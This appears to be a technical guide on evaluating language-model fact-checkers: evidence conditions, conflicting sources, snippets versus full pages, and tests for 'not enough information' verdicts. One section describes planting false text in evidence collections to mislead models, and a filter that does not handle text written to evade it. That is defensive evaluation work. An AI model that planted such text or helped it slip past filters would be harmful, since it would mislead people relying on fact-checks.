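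To test whether a model's verdict depends on the number of pages on each side, a builder can start with one page that supports the claim and one that contradicts it, then add copies of the first and record the verdict each time. The builder should then repeat the test with copies of the other page. Adding copies should not change the verdict in either test. A third run should add irrelevant pages of similar length instead, because a longer input may change the verdict whatever it contains.

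*Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) describes a test of this kind, in which language models first received one supporting and one opposing document, then further documents on one side. Repeating a document's content still affected the models' answers, though less than when they had started with no documents. The effect of paraphrased copies levelled off sooner than that of distinct documents, which is partly reasonable because distinct documents may be independent. The earliest documents also had a disproportionate influence, so the test should be run with the pages in more than one order.

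### Compare no evidence, retrieved evidence and gold evidence

When a verdict is wrong, the search may have failed to find the right page or the model may have misread it. To tell these errors apart, the builder runs the same model on the same claims three times, once with no evidence, once with the retrieved evidence and once with gold evidence. The prompt should change as little as possible between runs. The difference between the first two scores is the effect of the search results, and the difference between the last two suggests how much the score could improve with better retrieval.

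These averages don't explain individual errors. For each claim, the builder should therefore also record:

1. whether the needed evidence was available in the collection that the system searched
2. whether the search retrieved it
3. whether it was in the text that the model read, since most systems pass on only some of what they retrieve

If the evidence was missing at any of these points, the first such point is the place to start. If the model read all the evidence and still gave the wrong verdict, more searching is unlikely to help.

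Gold evidence can make better retrieval look more valuable than it is. In AVeriTeC, the gold evidence consists of answers that annotators wrote, and an answer may state the fact-checker's conclusion. A real search would return web pages that the model had to interpret itself. Gold evidence can also reveal which claims are labelled NEI. If it includes only passages that support or refute a claim, an NEI claim has none, and the model can infer the label from the empty field.

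### When retrieved evidence makes verdicts worse

*How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues, August 2026) reports these comparisons on four datasets: AVeriTeC, SciFact (expert-written biomedical claims), ClimateCheck (social media posts paired with scientific abstracts) and ClimateFEVER (climate claims paired with sentences from Wikipedia). The table shows changes in accuracy, in percentage points, for two sizes of Llama 3.1.

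| Dataset | Adding retrieved evidence, 8B | Adding retrieved evidence, 70B | Replacing it with gold, 8B | Replacing it with gold, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVeriTeC | +21.6 | +6.8 | +16 | +14 |
| SciFact | +0.3 | +0.3 | +19 | +18 |
| ClimateCheck | −24.4 | −19.4 | +14 | +15 |
| ClimateFEVER | +3.9 | +20.1 | +20 | +22 |

Gold evidence improved accuracy by 14 to 22 points over retrieved evidence. Retrieved evidence helped on AVeriTeC, but on ClimateCheck both models did much better with no evidence.

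Searching for evidence in ClimateCheck was hard because the posts contain slang and hashtags, while the collection holds 394,269 formal abstracts. On average, a claim and its gold evidence shared 4.7 per cent of their combined vocabulary, about half the figure for AVeriTeC. The top five results of a simple word-matching search included just 8 per cent of the relevant abstracts.

The ClimateCheck results of Usmanova and colleagues only partly support their conclusion that retrieval is the main bottleneck. The smaller model was right on 52.6 per cent of claims with no evidence and 28.2 per cent with retrieved evidence. Adding 14 points for gold evidence gives about 42 per cent. The larger model was right on 53.9 per cent with no evidence, 34.5 per cent with retrieved evidence and about 50 per cent with gold evidence. Both models therefore seem to have done worse with gold evidence than with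 none, which suggests that they also had trouble relating abstracts to informal posts. The gold-evidence figures are approximate, because the paper names different word-matching methods for the two comparisons.

The researchers treat differences of less than about five points in these scores as noise. They had two language models review 40 errors, and both classified 38 per cent of them as labelling mistakes or debatable cases. By the five-point threshold, the retrieved evidence had no measurable effect on SciFact.

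They also ran the three conditions with a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, on small samples:

| Evidence | AVeriTeC accuracy, 63 claims | ClimateCheck accuracy, 55 claims |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0 | 69.1 |
| Retrieved | 38.1 | 60.0 |
| Gold | 87.3 | 70.9 |

Here retrieved evidence hurt performance on AVeriTeC too, by 43 points. This may be because the model answered NEI when the retrieved passages didn't settle the claim, which counts as an error if the dataset's label is "refuted". A builder who sees such a drop can check this by counting how many verdicts changed to NEI and how many changed from "supported" to "refuted" or the reverse. Only the second group suggests that the pages misled the model.

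Compared with no evidence, gold evidence added only four correct verdicts on AVeriTeC and one on ClimateCheck. Claude could therefore settle most of these claims from memory or general knowledge, so the samples can't show how much it would need a search for a new claim. Letting it request a second search when it was unsure raised accuracy on AVeriTeC from 38.1 to 47.6 per cent. On ClimateCheck, accuracy fell from 60.0 to 56.4 per cent, a difference of two claims.

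*COMMUNITYFACT* (Singh, Mujtahid and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results with live web search. The claims it tests come from 2025 posts on X and the Community Notes attached to them, which are corrections that volunteers write and rate. On 3,578 test claims, search raised macro-F1 from 38.1 to 75.6 for GPT-5-nano, from 68.0 to 78.1 for Gemini-2.5-Flash and from 53.9 to 83.8 for Grok 4.3. Some of the gain may come from extra reasoning, since Grok scored 71.6 when it reasoned at length without searching.

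This test also favours search because, unlike the one on AVeriTeC, its only labels are "true" and "false". Unhelpful pages therefore can't lead the model to answer NEI, and it can fall back on what it learned in training. A live search may also return corrections published after the claim. Even so, the result shows that the harm on ClimateCheck isn't typical of all web search.

### When the model has the evidence and is still wrong

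In November 2026, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues recorded how far the needed evidence got for each claim (*Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, 2026). They used 100 claims from FEVER, 93 from FEVER 2.0, a set of claims written to fool classifiers, and 100 from AVeriTeC. Qwen 3.5, a language model with 9 billion parameters, read up to eight passages and gave a verdict.

To make the evidence easy to find, the researchers first limited the search to small collections built from the annotators' evidence. These held 46 passages for FEVER, 52 for FEVER 2.0 and at most ten question-and-answer pairs for each AVeriTeC claim. They then repeated the test with 20.8 million Wikipedia passages and, for AVeriTeC, a large collection of archived web pages for each claim. The table covers the 228 claims that had annotated evidence.

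| Where the evidence was when the verdict was wrong | Small collections | Full collections |
|---|---|---|
| Not in the collection | 0 | 37 |
| In the collection but not retrieved | 0 | 28 |
| Retrieved but not shown to the model | 2 | 3 |
| Run failed for technical reasons | 4 | 2 |
| All shown to the model | 56 | 20 |
| Total errors | 62 | 90 |

For 56 of the 62 errors with the small collections, the model's input included all the reference evidence. That share is a poor guide to real searches, because almost any search of such small collections would find the evidence. But the model still makes many errors when retrieval succeeds.

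In 33 of the 56 cases, the right verdict was "supported" or "refuted" but the system answered NEI. The model itself answered NEI in 15 of these cases. In the other 18, it gave a definite verdict, but the program's safety checks replaced it with NEI. For example, one FEVER claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The model found the sentence that refutes this and reasoned correctly, but then entered "supported" as its verdict. Because no passage backed that verdict, a check changed it to NEI.

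Another check applied to claims about what someone had said, which it identified by words such as "declared". It classified a claim that 35 per cent of revenue "goes to states" as reported speech because it matched "states" as a verb. On AVeriTeC, the checks reduced the number of correct verdicts from 71 to 65 out of 100, one fewer than always answering "refuted" would have produced. Measuring only accuracy would have made the model seem overcautious. To catch such faults, a builder should save the model's verdict before any rule changes it.

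With the full collections, accuracy fell from 81 to 62 per cent on FEVER, from 74 to 57 on FEVER 2.0 and from 65 to 36 on AVeriTeC. Of the 99 AVeriTeC claims whose annotations cited a web page, only 39 had every cited page in the collection, and the model was shown text from all the cited pages for only six. Even then, the text may have come from the wrong part of a page, so some of the 20 errors in the row "All shown to the model" may not belong there. A missing page didn't necessarily cause the error either, because other pages can also contain enough evidence.

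The effect of irrelevant pages is clearer with Wikipedia. The model made 27 errors on claims with evidence with both the small collections and the full one. Almost all the loss came from the 65 claims labelled NEI, where correct answers fell from 49 to 14. The small collections had nothing on the subject of 39 of these claims, which made NEI an easy answer. The full collection had pages on the subject, and the model answered "supported" or "refuted" for 48 of the 51 NEI claims it got wrong. A test that pairs NEI claims with empty or unrelated evidence would miss this weakness.

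Nobody checked whether those 48 verdicts were justified. FEVER's annotators could have missed a relevant sentence in Wikipedia, so the model may sometimes have been right and the label wrong. Reading a sample of these verdicts with their evidence would show how often that happened.

Extra searching did little to recover the lost accuracy. An agent that chose its own searches was right on 54.2 per cent of 714 further Wikipedia claims, compared with 55.7 per cent for a single search, although it made nearly nine times as many calls to the language model. It did six points better than a single search on the 100 AVeriTeC claims, but a difference of that size could be due to chance.

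Repeating a run can change the score. When the researchers repeated the single search with the full collections, the model received identical input for 292 of the 293 claims but gave a different verdict on 32. Accuracy changed by two to five points on each dataset. A builder should run each condition at least twice before attributing a small difference to the evidence.

### Give the model pages that disagree

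In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024), an early test of conflicting evidence, Wan and colleagues collected controversial yes-or-no questions and paragraphs arguing for each answer. They gave a model one paragraph from each side and recorded which one its answer agreed with. They showed each pair in both orders so that a preference for the first paragraph would not distort the result. A paragraph's win rate is the share of its pairings in which the model's answer agreed with it.

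The researchers also asked models whether they found a paragraph persuasive, but the answers were only weakly related to which paragraphs won. To learn what influenced a verdict, a builder should therefore change the evidence and check whether the verdict changes, rather than rely on the model's own account.

Win rates measure influence but not accuracy, because a controversial question may have no settled answer. *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* (2025) introduces CONFACT, a dataset with known answers. Its builders started with 3,180 claims, 566 from AVeriTeC and 2,614 from FactCheckQA, and used only claims with a clear verdict. They looked for claims likely to bring up conflicting sources, especially those linked to misinformation, and made sure the retrieved documents disagreed. The sources vary in credibility, so a model has to select which to rely on.

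Because every CONFACT claim is clearly true or false, a model can't do well by calling the question open whenever two pages disagree. A similar test should include true claims that unreliable pages deny as well as false claims that they support. Otherwise a model could succeed by always siding with the denial. The side with better evidence should also have fewer pages about half the time, so that counting pages doesn't help.

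*ConflictScore* (2026) uses a prompt that points out the conflicting evidence behind a model's first answer, to have the model reconsider which sources are most reliable. A builder testing such a prompt should also try it on cases where the first answer was right, because the model may abandon a correct verdict when asked to reconsider.

Changing the search can have little effect on the verdict. *(Fact) Check Your Bias* (2025) had a language model write imaginary fact-checks of 500 claims, in versions that were positive, negative or neutral towards the claim, and used them as search queries. About half the documents retrieved in one condition were unique to it, but the verdicts stayed much the same. The paper treats this as robustness. It could also mean that the model relied on memory and made little use of the documents, which a run with no evidence would help to detect.

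### Add false text on purpose

A planted false page can affect a verdict in the same way as a page that is wrong by accident. Schlichtkrull tested planted documents in 60 invented scenarios, in which a model acted as a research assistant and decided whether to include a document in a summary for its user. The 19 models passed on the false document in 62 to 98 per cent of cases. Every model did so less often when it also received a fact-check, but the rates still ranged from 3 to 77 per cent.

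These rates cover only false documents, so a model that rejected everything would get a perfect score. A test for a fact-checker should also include true documents. The simplest design starts with claims that the model judges correctly when given sufficient evidence, then adds one false page to each. A second run adds an irrelevant page of the same length instead. The difference between the two runs is the effect of the false content.

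Qazi, McCrae and Nasir studied false text on a larger scale in *Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking* (November 2026). They used two datasets of claims with web reports as evidence: RAWFC, which has three labels, and LIAR-RAW, which has six. For each training claim, they had a language model write five plausible sentences that pointed to a wrong label, and added these to the evidence collection. The false sentences made up 3.1 per cent of the RAWFC collection and 7.4 per cent of the LIAR-RAW one, but up to 35.2 per cent of the items retrieved as evidence. They were retrieved so often because the model had written them about the same claims that were used as queries.

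In single training runs, F1 fell by as much as 46.9 per cent, from 0.280 to 0.148. The table gives averages over five runs, using two retrieval models. The last column shows the effect of a filter the researchers designed.

| Dataset and retrieval model | Clean evidence | With false text | With false text and filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAWFC, Nomic | 0.556 | 0.519 | 0.570 |
| RAWFC, Qwen | 0.574 | 0.533 | 0.563 |
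| LIAR-RAW, Nomic | 0.271 | 0.140 | 0.236 |
| LIAR-RAW, Qwen | 0.266 | 0.133 | 0.239 |

Qazi and colleagues added false text to the evidence for training claims, which halved F1 on LIAR-RAW and lowered it by about 7 per cent on RAWFC. The test claims had clean evidence, so the results don't show what happens when a trained classifier reads a false page.

The classifiers may have learned a shortcut. In the training data, true claims came with extra sentences that denied them, while false claims came with extra sentences that supported them. A classifier could learn to label a claim "true" when the evidence denies it and "false" when the evidence supports it, a rule that fails on clean evidence. Testing the same classifiers with contaminated evidence would help to check this explanation. If they learned this rule, they should do better with the false text than without it.

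The filter keeps the ten least suspicious of 20 retrieved sentences. A sentence is more suspicious if it is unlike the other retrieved sentences, or if its vocabulary differs from that of the largest group. The filter removed 70 to 86 per cent of the false sentences, whereas discarding ten sentences at random would remove about half. On clean evidence, it changed F1 by at most 0.012, which is within the variation between runs.

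The filter's main weakness is the assumption that the largest group is genuine. In the tap-water example, the seven copies of the false report would form that group, so the filter could treat the laboratory's correction as an outlier and remove the only page that refutes the claim. Before using such a filter on web results, a builder should merge the copies and test the filter on claims where most of the retrieved pages are wrong. Qazi and colleagues didn't test the filter against false text written to get past it.

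## Test whether the model notices context missing from a snippet

An accurate page can still mislead a classifier that reads only the two lines a search engine extracts from it. The rest of the page may contradict those lines, or show that they are years old or come from an unreliable source. Developers can measure how often this happens by giving the model more of the same page and comparing its verdicts. They can then delete the text that shows whether the claim is true, and test whether the model detects that context is missing.

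### What a snippet can leave out

Suppose a local newspaper publishes this article:

> 4 May 2019. Hundreds of residents have shared a post saying Millbrook council will charge £50 from June for feeding ducks in the park. The council says it will not charge anyone. The post came from the Millbrook Goose, a satirical website.

A search for the claim that the council will charge £50 for feeding ducks might return this snippet:

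> … Millbrook council will charge £50 for feeding ducks in the park from June …

Every word of the snippet is in the article, but the snippet supports the claim and the article refutes it. The table shows what a careful reader could conclude after restoring one missing part.

| Part put back | What the text now shows | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| None | The council will introduce a charge | Supported |
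| The attribution to a post | Somebody says there will be a charge | NEI |
| The council's denial | The council rejects the statement | Refuted, or at least disputed |
| The notice of satire | The statement began as a joke | Refuted or NEI |
| The date | The charge was due in June 2019 | Supported for a claim from May 2019, NEI for one from 2026 |

A snippet tends to be the part of the page most similar to the query, so a search for a rumour often returns the sentence that repeats it. The denial here doesn't mention ducks, the park or £50, so a program that matches words would be unlikely to include it.

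A model that answers "supported" has read this snippet correctly, because the snippet leaves out the denial. At most, the model could notice that the extract starts mid-sentence and has no date or speaker, then answer NEI or open the page. People who judge snippets need to do the same. Glockner and colleagues told their annotators to consult the original page when a snippet was unclear, because snippets often contain incomplete sentences.

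Snippets more often leave out information than reverse the meaning of a source. *VERISCORE* (2024) describes a system that uses Google snippets to check long answers from language models. Its developers reviewed 80 claims, half of which the system had marked as unsupported. They found no direct evidence against the unsupported claims. Instead, the snippets didn't mention some part of the claim or didn't connect its parts. An "unsupported" label may therefore reflect incomplete snippets rather than a false claim.

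### Compare the snippet, the passage and the full page

The builder saves each page at the time of the search and prepares three versions of the evidence: the snippet, the passage around it and the full text. If a snippet joins fragments from different parts of a page, the passage should include the text around each fragment. All three versions should keep the same title, since titles alone can reveal a verdict. This test uses only pages that the search found, unlike a comparison with gold evidence.

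Someone who hasn't seen the fact-checker's verdict then labels what each version justifies. The dataset's label can't do this job, because it describes the claim and not the text. The results can point to different faults:

- If the model's verdict changes correctly with the text, the model reads well but needs longer evidence.
- If the verdict stays the same when the text justifies a different one, the model is probably relying on memory or a shortcut.
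- If the snippet is insufficient and the model still answers "supported" or "refuted", it doesn't recognise the gap.

A language model also needs a prompt that says what NEI means. *LLMpedia* (2026), which checks statements that language models generate from memory, uses a prompt that allows "refuted" only if the evidence explicitly contradicts the claim. If the evidence doesn't mention the matter, the verdict must be "insufficient". The prompt includes three worked examples, because a model without this rule tends to treat a lack of evidence as refutation, which inflates the number of claims judged false.

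Hu and colleagues compared the three versions on XFact, a multilingual dataset of real claims, using a BERT classifier. With snippets, its F1 was 40.9. Adding the six sentences next to each snippet gave 41.7, and adding twelve gave 41.6. These differences are smaller than the variation between training runs. With full documents, F1 rose to 46.0.

The full documents helped partly because the system selected sentences from them. Hu and colleagues trained a component to pick out useful sentences and used it on the snippets and the documents but not on the passages of neighbouring sentences, so the comparison with those passages is uneven. A simpler selection method also scored higher with documents (44.0) than with snippets (38.9). In their manual check, only about half of the useful sentences were in three consecutive paragraphs, so a short passage would often miss useful information from the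 full page.

### Delete the part that settles the claim

Longer evidence helps only if the model uses the relevant part. To test this, the builder starts with a claim that the model judges correctly from a page that settles it, then deletes the decisive text from the page. The verdict should change to "not enough information" (NEI). As a control, the builder deletes an irrelevant sentence of similar length from the same page, which should leave the verdict unchanged.

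A person has to check the text that remains after the deletion. In the duck article, deleting the council's denial isn't enough, because many readers would still reject a claim that began as satire. If the notice of satire is also deleted, the reader has only an anonymous post, and NEI is the right answer. Deng and colleagues' test instead deletes whatever the model cites, which can leave other decisive sentences in place.

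In *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence*, Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2022) ran a large test of this kind. They trained three small models (BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT) on FEVER, VitaminC and HoVer, a dataset whose claims need evidence from several Wikipedia articles. A program then removed either a whole sentence from the evidence or a grammatically optional part of one, such as a date, number, adjective, adverb or subordinate clause.

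One claim was that Arthur Jeffrey Dempster discovered uranium-235 in 2005, but the evidence gave the year as 1935. Without "in 1935", the evidence neither refutes nor supports the claimed date.

The researchers used only examples that all three models had judged correctly with the full evidence. They selected 1,000 edited examples for which all three models still treated the evidence as sufficient, 1,000 for which all three treated it as insufficient, and 1,000 on which the models disagreed. Three crowd workers judged whether the remaining text was enough to reach the original verdict without using their own knowledge. The workers agreed well, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.81.

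When all three models treated the evidence as insufficient, the annotators agreed in 972 of 1,000 cases. When all three treated it as sufficient, the annotators found it insufficient in 430 of 1,000, so agreement among three models is weak evidence that a text is sufficient. That 43 per cent is not the rate at which these models miss deletions in general, because the researchers fixed the size of each group.

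The models had the most trouble with missing sentences in HoVer. In 156 of the 200 cases where all the models kept their verdict after a sentence was removed, the annotators found the remaining evidence insufficient. For smaller deletions in the same dataset, the figure was 55 of 200. Atanasova and colleagues suggest that the models struggled to combine facts from several sentences.

Among the smaller deletions, models recognised 63 per cent of the gaps left by dates but only 21 per cent of those left by adverbs. The result for dates offers limited reassurance about search snippets. The program removed dates from inside the evidence sentence, often where the claim also gave a date, which made the mismatch easy to see. A snippet is more likely to omit the page's date.

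Atanasova and colleagues also avoided deletions that would turn support into refutation or the reverse, so their test covers gaps in the evidence but not reversals like the one the duck snippet produces.

### Train on evidence with parts removed

The same edits can serve as training data. In the version that Atanasova and colleagues call counterfactual augmentation, they added three kinds of example to the ordinary training set:

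- the original evidence with parts removed, labelled NEI if two other models judged it insufficient
- the original evidence with an extra sentence that shared many words with the claim, labelled with the original verdict
- the extra sentence alone, labelled NEI

The last kind should discourage the model from treating shared words as support. The contrastive version uses the same examples to train the model's internal representations. It pulls the representation of the original evidence towards that of the version with the extra sentence and pushes it away from those of the insufficient versions.

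The table shows macro-F1 on the edited test examples for BERT and RoBERTa.

| Dataset and model | Ordinary training | Contrastive | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER, BERT | 59.5 | 65.8 | 67.2 |
| FEVER, RoBERTa | 59.1 | 68.0 | 69.6 |
| HoVer, BERT | 58.2 | 74.9 | 75.0 |
| HoVer, RoBERTa | 64.8 | 75.4 | 77.1 |
| VitaminC, BERT | 58.5 | 62.3 | 72.9 |
| VitaminC, RoBERTa | 69.1 | 72.2 | 75.8 |

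Counterfactual training improved every model, including ALBERT, by 6 to 17 points. It also raised scores on the ordinary test sets by up to 2.6 points and reduced reliance on the claim's wording. On the edited HoVer examples, BERT had given a definite verdict for 36 per cent of claims when shown no evidence. After either kind of training, the figure was below 1 per cent.

Some of the gain on the edited examples was to be expected, because the same program made the deletions for training and testing. The scores are dated, since these models are far weaker than current language models, but the difficulty has persisted. Pavlíček and colleagues report that no system in the second AVeriTeC shared task scored above 0.1 on either the "not enough evidence" or the "conflicting evidence" label.

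Atanasova and colleagues also replaced each claim's evidence with text from another claim, choosing the text that shared the most words with it. After ordinary training on FEVER, all three models answered NEI in more than 80 per cent of these cases. NEI is always the right answer on this test, so this accuracy figure isn't directly comparable with the macro-F1 scores above. But it suggests that models can reject evidence about the wrong subject and still fail to notice that a relevant text lacks one necessary fact.

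### Check how the NEI examples were made

A dataset can hide this weakness if its NEI examples are too easy. An NEI claim has no decisive sentence for annotators to mark, so someone has to choose what text to use instead. If the field is left empty, as sometimes happens when filters remove leaked verdicts and late pages, a model can learn to predict NEI from the empty field alone.

In May 2026, Qiu, Han and Huang (2026), in *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, tested the effect with claims from SciFact. They made five versions of the data. Each test set had the same 76 supported, 40 refuted and 61 NEI claims, and only the evidence for the NEI claims changed:

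- **Placeholder:** a fixed marker in place of the evidence.
- **Unrelated:** text from a different claim or document.
- **Position:** sentences that don't settle the claim, taken from a predictable place in a document.
- **Near miss:** text that shares many words with the claim but doesn't settle it.
- **Cited:** text from a paper that the dataset links to the claim, but not the passage that settles it.

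They trained DeBERTa, a later relative of BERT, on each version and tested it on all five. The table gives the F1 score for the NEI label on four of the tests. The last row is for a model trained on a mixture of all five versions.

| NEI evidence in training | Placeholder test | Unrelated test | Near-miss test | Cited test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placeholder | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Position | 1.000 | 0.063 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
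| Unrelated | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.445 | 0.294 |
| Near miss | 0.725 | 0.676 | 0.675 | 0.561 |
| Cited | 0.768 | 0.599 | 0.508 | 0.578 |
| All five | 0.903 | 0.901 | 0.802 | 0.803 |

A model trained with placeholders recognised every placeholder and none of the texts that were related but insufficient. Two other small models, each trained from five random starts, gave the same result. Training on unrelated text worked better, but that model had mostly learned to detect a change of subject.

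Some of the harder texts might have settled the claim, which would make the NEI label wrong, so two annotators read 250 of them. They found that 27 supported or refuted the claim. Qiu and colleagues then tested the models on 54 confirmed examples that were not in the training data. The placeholder model labelled none of them NEI and 87 per cent "supported". It gave NEI an average probability of about 1 per cent, so raising the threshold for a definite verdict would hardly have helped. The model trained on near misses labelled 69 per cent of the examples NEI, and the one trained on all five versions labelled 92 per cent NEI.

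The test has only 54 examples, all from one scientific dataset. That is too few to distinguish models with similar scores, but a difference between 0 and 69 per cent is far too large to be chance. Scores also fell from perfect to zero in simpler tests on FEVER and HoVer.

Language models can lose the ability too. Qwen2.5-7B recognised 96 per cent of the confirmed examples before any extra training and 1 per cent after training with placeholders.

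The model's first score was partly due to its answering NEI too often. Before the extra training, it gave that answer for 45 per cent of the ordinary test claims, although only 34 per cent had that label, and its F1 on refuted claims was 0.53. Training on all five versions brought the share of NEI answers down to the correct 34 per cent and raised F1 on refuted claims to 0.80. The model still labelled 86 per cent of the confirmed examples correctly. The retrained model is better, although it would score lower on a test containing only NEI claims.

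Qiu and colleagues recommend reporting the NEI score separately for each way of making the examples, along with how often the model wrongly answers "supported" or "refuted". The examples should also resemble what the system's own search returns when it fails. For a system that reads snippets, these results will mostly be short extracts on the right subject with something missing, and rarely empty fields.

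### Record whether a search agent opens the page

When snippets are insufficient, a system that can open pages can do so instead of answering NEI. In *Retrieved but Not Read* (October 2026), Walters, Chen and Toni examined how often language models do this. They collected 225 facts that had changed after 16 February 2026, the latest stated training cutoff among the models they tested, so a model that answered from memory would usually be wrong. The facts included athletes' clubs, company revenues, deaths and warnings on drug labels.

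For example, a model using its own web search received the date 8 August 2026 and the claim that Alex Chriss was PayPal's chief executive. It searched once, opened none of the 18 results and accepted the claim, citing an old article on PayPal's website. The claim was false because Enrique Lores had taken over on 1 March.

To compare models fairly, the researchers saved a list of ten search results for each of 223 facts. Every model saw the same titles, addresses and snippets, and could open the saved pages. If the page with the correct answer wasn't among the original ten, the researchers added it, so a model could always reach the answer.

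In the table, "open questions" ask for the current value, and "claim checks" ask whether a statement with the old or the new value is accurate. Accuracy excludes cases where the model declined to answer. The share of unopened searches also covers several other kinds of prompt. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Answered without opening a page | Accuracy, open questions | Accuracy, claim checks |
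|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 2.6 | 92.4 | 93.1 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 7.9 | 95.4 | 92.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 9.9 | 91.8 | 89.6 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 13.4 | 94.4 | 93.8 |
| Gemma-4-31B with reasoning | 56.5 | 89.6 | 77.5 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 64.6 | 92.0 | 77.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 76.0 | 85.8 | 85.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna with its own search | 53.6 | 93.5 | 97.5 |

With the fixed menus, the four models that usually opened a page were right on 90 to 94 per cent of claim checks, while the three that usually didn't were right on 77 to 85 per cent. The two groups' scores overlapped on open questions, where Gemma was right 92.0 per cent of the time. A builder who tests an agent only on open questions could therefore miss a weakness in checking claims.

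Models don't always need to open the pages they find. With its own search, GPT-5.6 Luna opened no pages more than half the time and still had the best score on claim checks. That search returned 23 results on average, which may have given the model more to read before opening any pages.

Across all models on the fixed menus, 6.4 per cent of answers were outdated when the model opened no page, compared with 1.3 per cent when it opened and cited one. Some of this gap comes from differences between models, since Qwen3-8B was one of the weakest and the least likely to open a page.

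Walters and colleagues tested the effect more directly on 50 false claims that named an athlete's former club. With the menu, Gemma-4-31B accepted 14 of the 50, all without opening a page. When the researchers put the athlete's current Wikipedia page in the prompt, it accepted none. The number of accepted claims fell from 11 of 47 to 1 of 50 for gpt-oss-20b, and from 16 of 49 to 8 of 49 for Qwen3-8B. This change also removed the other search results, some of which mentioned the old club, so the improvement didn't come only from having the full page.

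For sports, 72 per cent of the menus had a snippet with the current club, and 70 per cent had one with the old club. The models therefore often saw both the right answer and the wrong one, and a date would have let them identify the current one. For drug labels, only 8 per cent of the menus had the current information in any snippet, so a model that answered without opening a page was usually guessing.

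Builders should therefore record how often the agent opens a page when the snippets are insufficient, and how often it does so when they already settle the claim. The first rate should be high, and a low second rate saves time. An agent can still make mistakes after opening the page, as Qwen3-8B's remaining errors show. In another test, models had to find the one outdated statement in a list. Repeating the question after each opened page corrected 41 of 157 failures, which suggests that some models had lost track of the task while reading.

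### Weigh longer evidence and caution against their costs

Full pages contain a lot of text that is irrelevant to the claim, and long ones take more compute to process. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, the classifier did best when the system selected about 12 sentences, or 191 tokens, from the documents. Removing the limit on the selection lowered F1 from 46.0 to 45.0, a small loss, but one that shows more text isn't automatically better.

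A verdict can also leak in more places on a full page. A word filter on snippets, such as the one in *Towards Automated Fact-Checking of Real-World Claims*, is adequate if the classifier reads only the snippets. If it reads the full page, a word such as "debunk" may appear in the tenth paragraph or in a list of related stories. A builder who moves from snippets to pages should therefore rerun the checks for fact-checks and later information on everything the model reads. Otherwise, accuracy might rise because the model copies verdicts and not because it has better context. Hu and colleagues reduced this risk in their version of XFact by removing pages published after the claim.

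Teaching a model to answer NEI may also lead it to give that answer when the evidence is sufficient. In the tests by Atanasova and colleagues, ALBERT was the best of the three models at recognising insufficient evidence and the worst at recognising sufficient evidence, while BERT showed the opposite pattern. Qiu and colleagues report an extreme case in which a RoBERTa model answered NEI for all 114 claims when the evidence was insufficient, but its accuracy on the same claims was about 1 per cent when the evidence was sufficient.

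*Knowing When Not to Answer* (Abdaljalil, 2026) tested six language models on scientific questions and claims. It found that their raw accuracy differed only modestly, while abstaining did much to control errors. This is a good reason to let a fact-checker abstain, but its error rate has to be reported with its coverage, the share of claims that receive a definite verdict. Suppose a model is wrong on 20 of 100 claims. If it abstains on 50 chosen at random, it will make about 10 errors on the other 50. That halves the number of errors but leaves the error rate at about 20 per cent, and abstaining is useful only if the rate falls too.

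Because language models can answer from memory, *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking* (2026) does not count every definite verdict given without evidence as a clear error. But if a system is supposed to base its verdicts on the evidence it shows, such a verdict is a failure even when it is correct.

Finally, a model may answer NEI because the text is short. Qiu and colleagues trained a DeBERTa model with placeholders. It recognised none of the 54 confirmed examples from a set averaging 217 tokens, but 90 per cent of another confirmed set, where the evidence averaged 24 tokens. The placeholder had only two tokens, whereas their published averages imply an average of about 265 for evidence that supported or refuted a claim in the SciFact test data. The model had probably learned that short evidence means NEI.

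Such a model would do well in a comparison of snippets and full pages, because it would answer NEI for the snippets and give a verdict for the pages. To rule this out, the test needs short evidence that settles the claim and long evidence that doesn't. For the duck claim, the short text could be one sentence in which the council says it will not charge anyone for feeding ducks. The long text could be the full article with the denial and the satire notice removed, padded with other local news. A model that judges whether the evidence is sufficient should answer "refuted" for the single sentence and NEI for the long page.

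## Change the tone or the source label and keep the content

Suppose the claim is that Millbrook council will not charge for feeding ducks. One page reads, "The council says nobody will have to pay to feed the ducks." Another reads, "The council is FUMING and says nobody will have to pay to feed the ducks!" The pages support the claim equally well. A classifier that has learned to associate angry writing with false rumours may accept the claim when given the first page and reject it when given the second.

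To test whether a fact-checking classifier relies on a shortcut, a builder changes one cue, such as the tone or the source label, keeps the content of the evidence fixed, and runs the same trained classifier on both versions. The flip rate is the share of verdicts that change. It can reveal a shortcut even when accuracy stays the same. For example, if a change of tone turns 8 verdicts out of 100 from correct to wrong and another 8 from wrong to correct, accuracy is unchanged but the flip rate is 16 per cent.

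A low flip rate is not enough, because a program that always answers "false" has a flip rate of zero. The classifier should also change its verdict when the decisive sentence is removed.

### Check that the rewrite means the same

Rewriting a text to change its tone can easily change its facts. If the original text states that feeding the ducks is free, "The council has slammed the duck-charge lie" drops that claim and adds an accusation of lying. "The council has no plans to charge" is calmer but weaker, since plans can change. If the verdict changes after either rewrite, the classifier may be responding correctly to the changed claim.

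In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) tested whether two programs preserved a text's meaning when they replaced words with supposed synonyms to change a classifier's answer. One program turned a film review's "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The researchers asked people to rate whether the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They proposed a minimum average of 4, but the two programs averaged 3.28 and 2.70. With stricter limits on meaning and grammar, one program's success rate fell from over 80 per cent to under 20.

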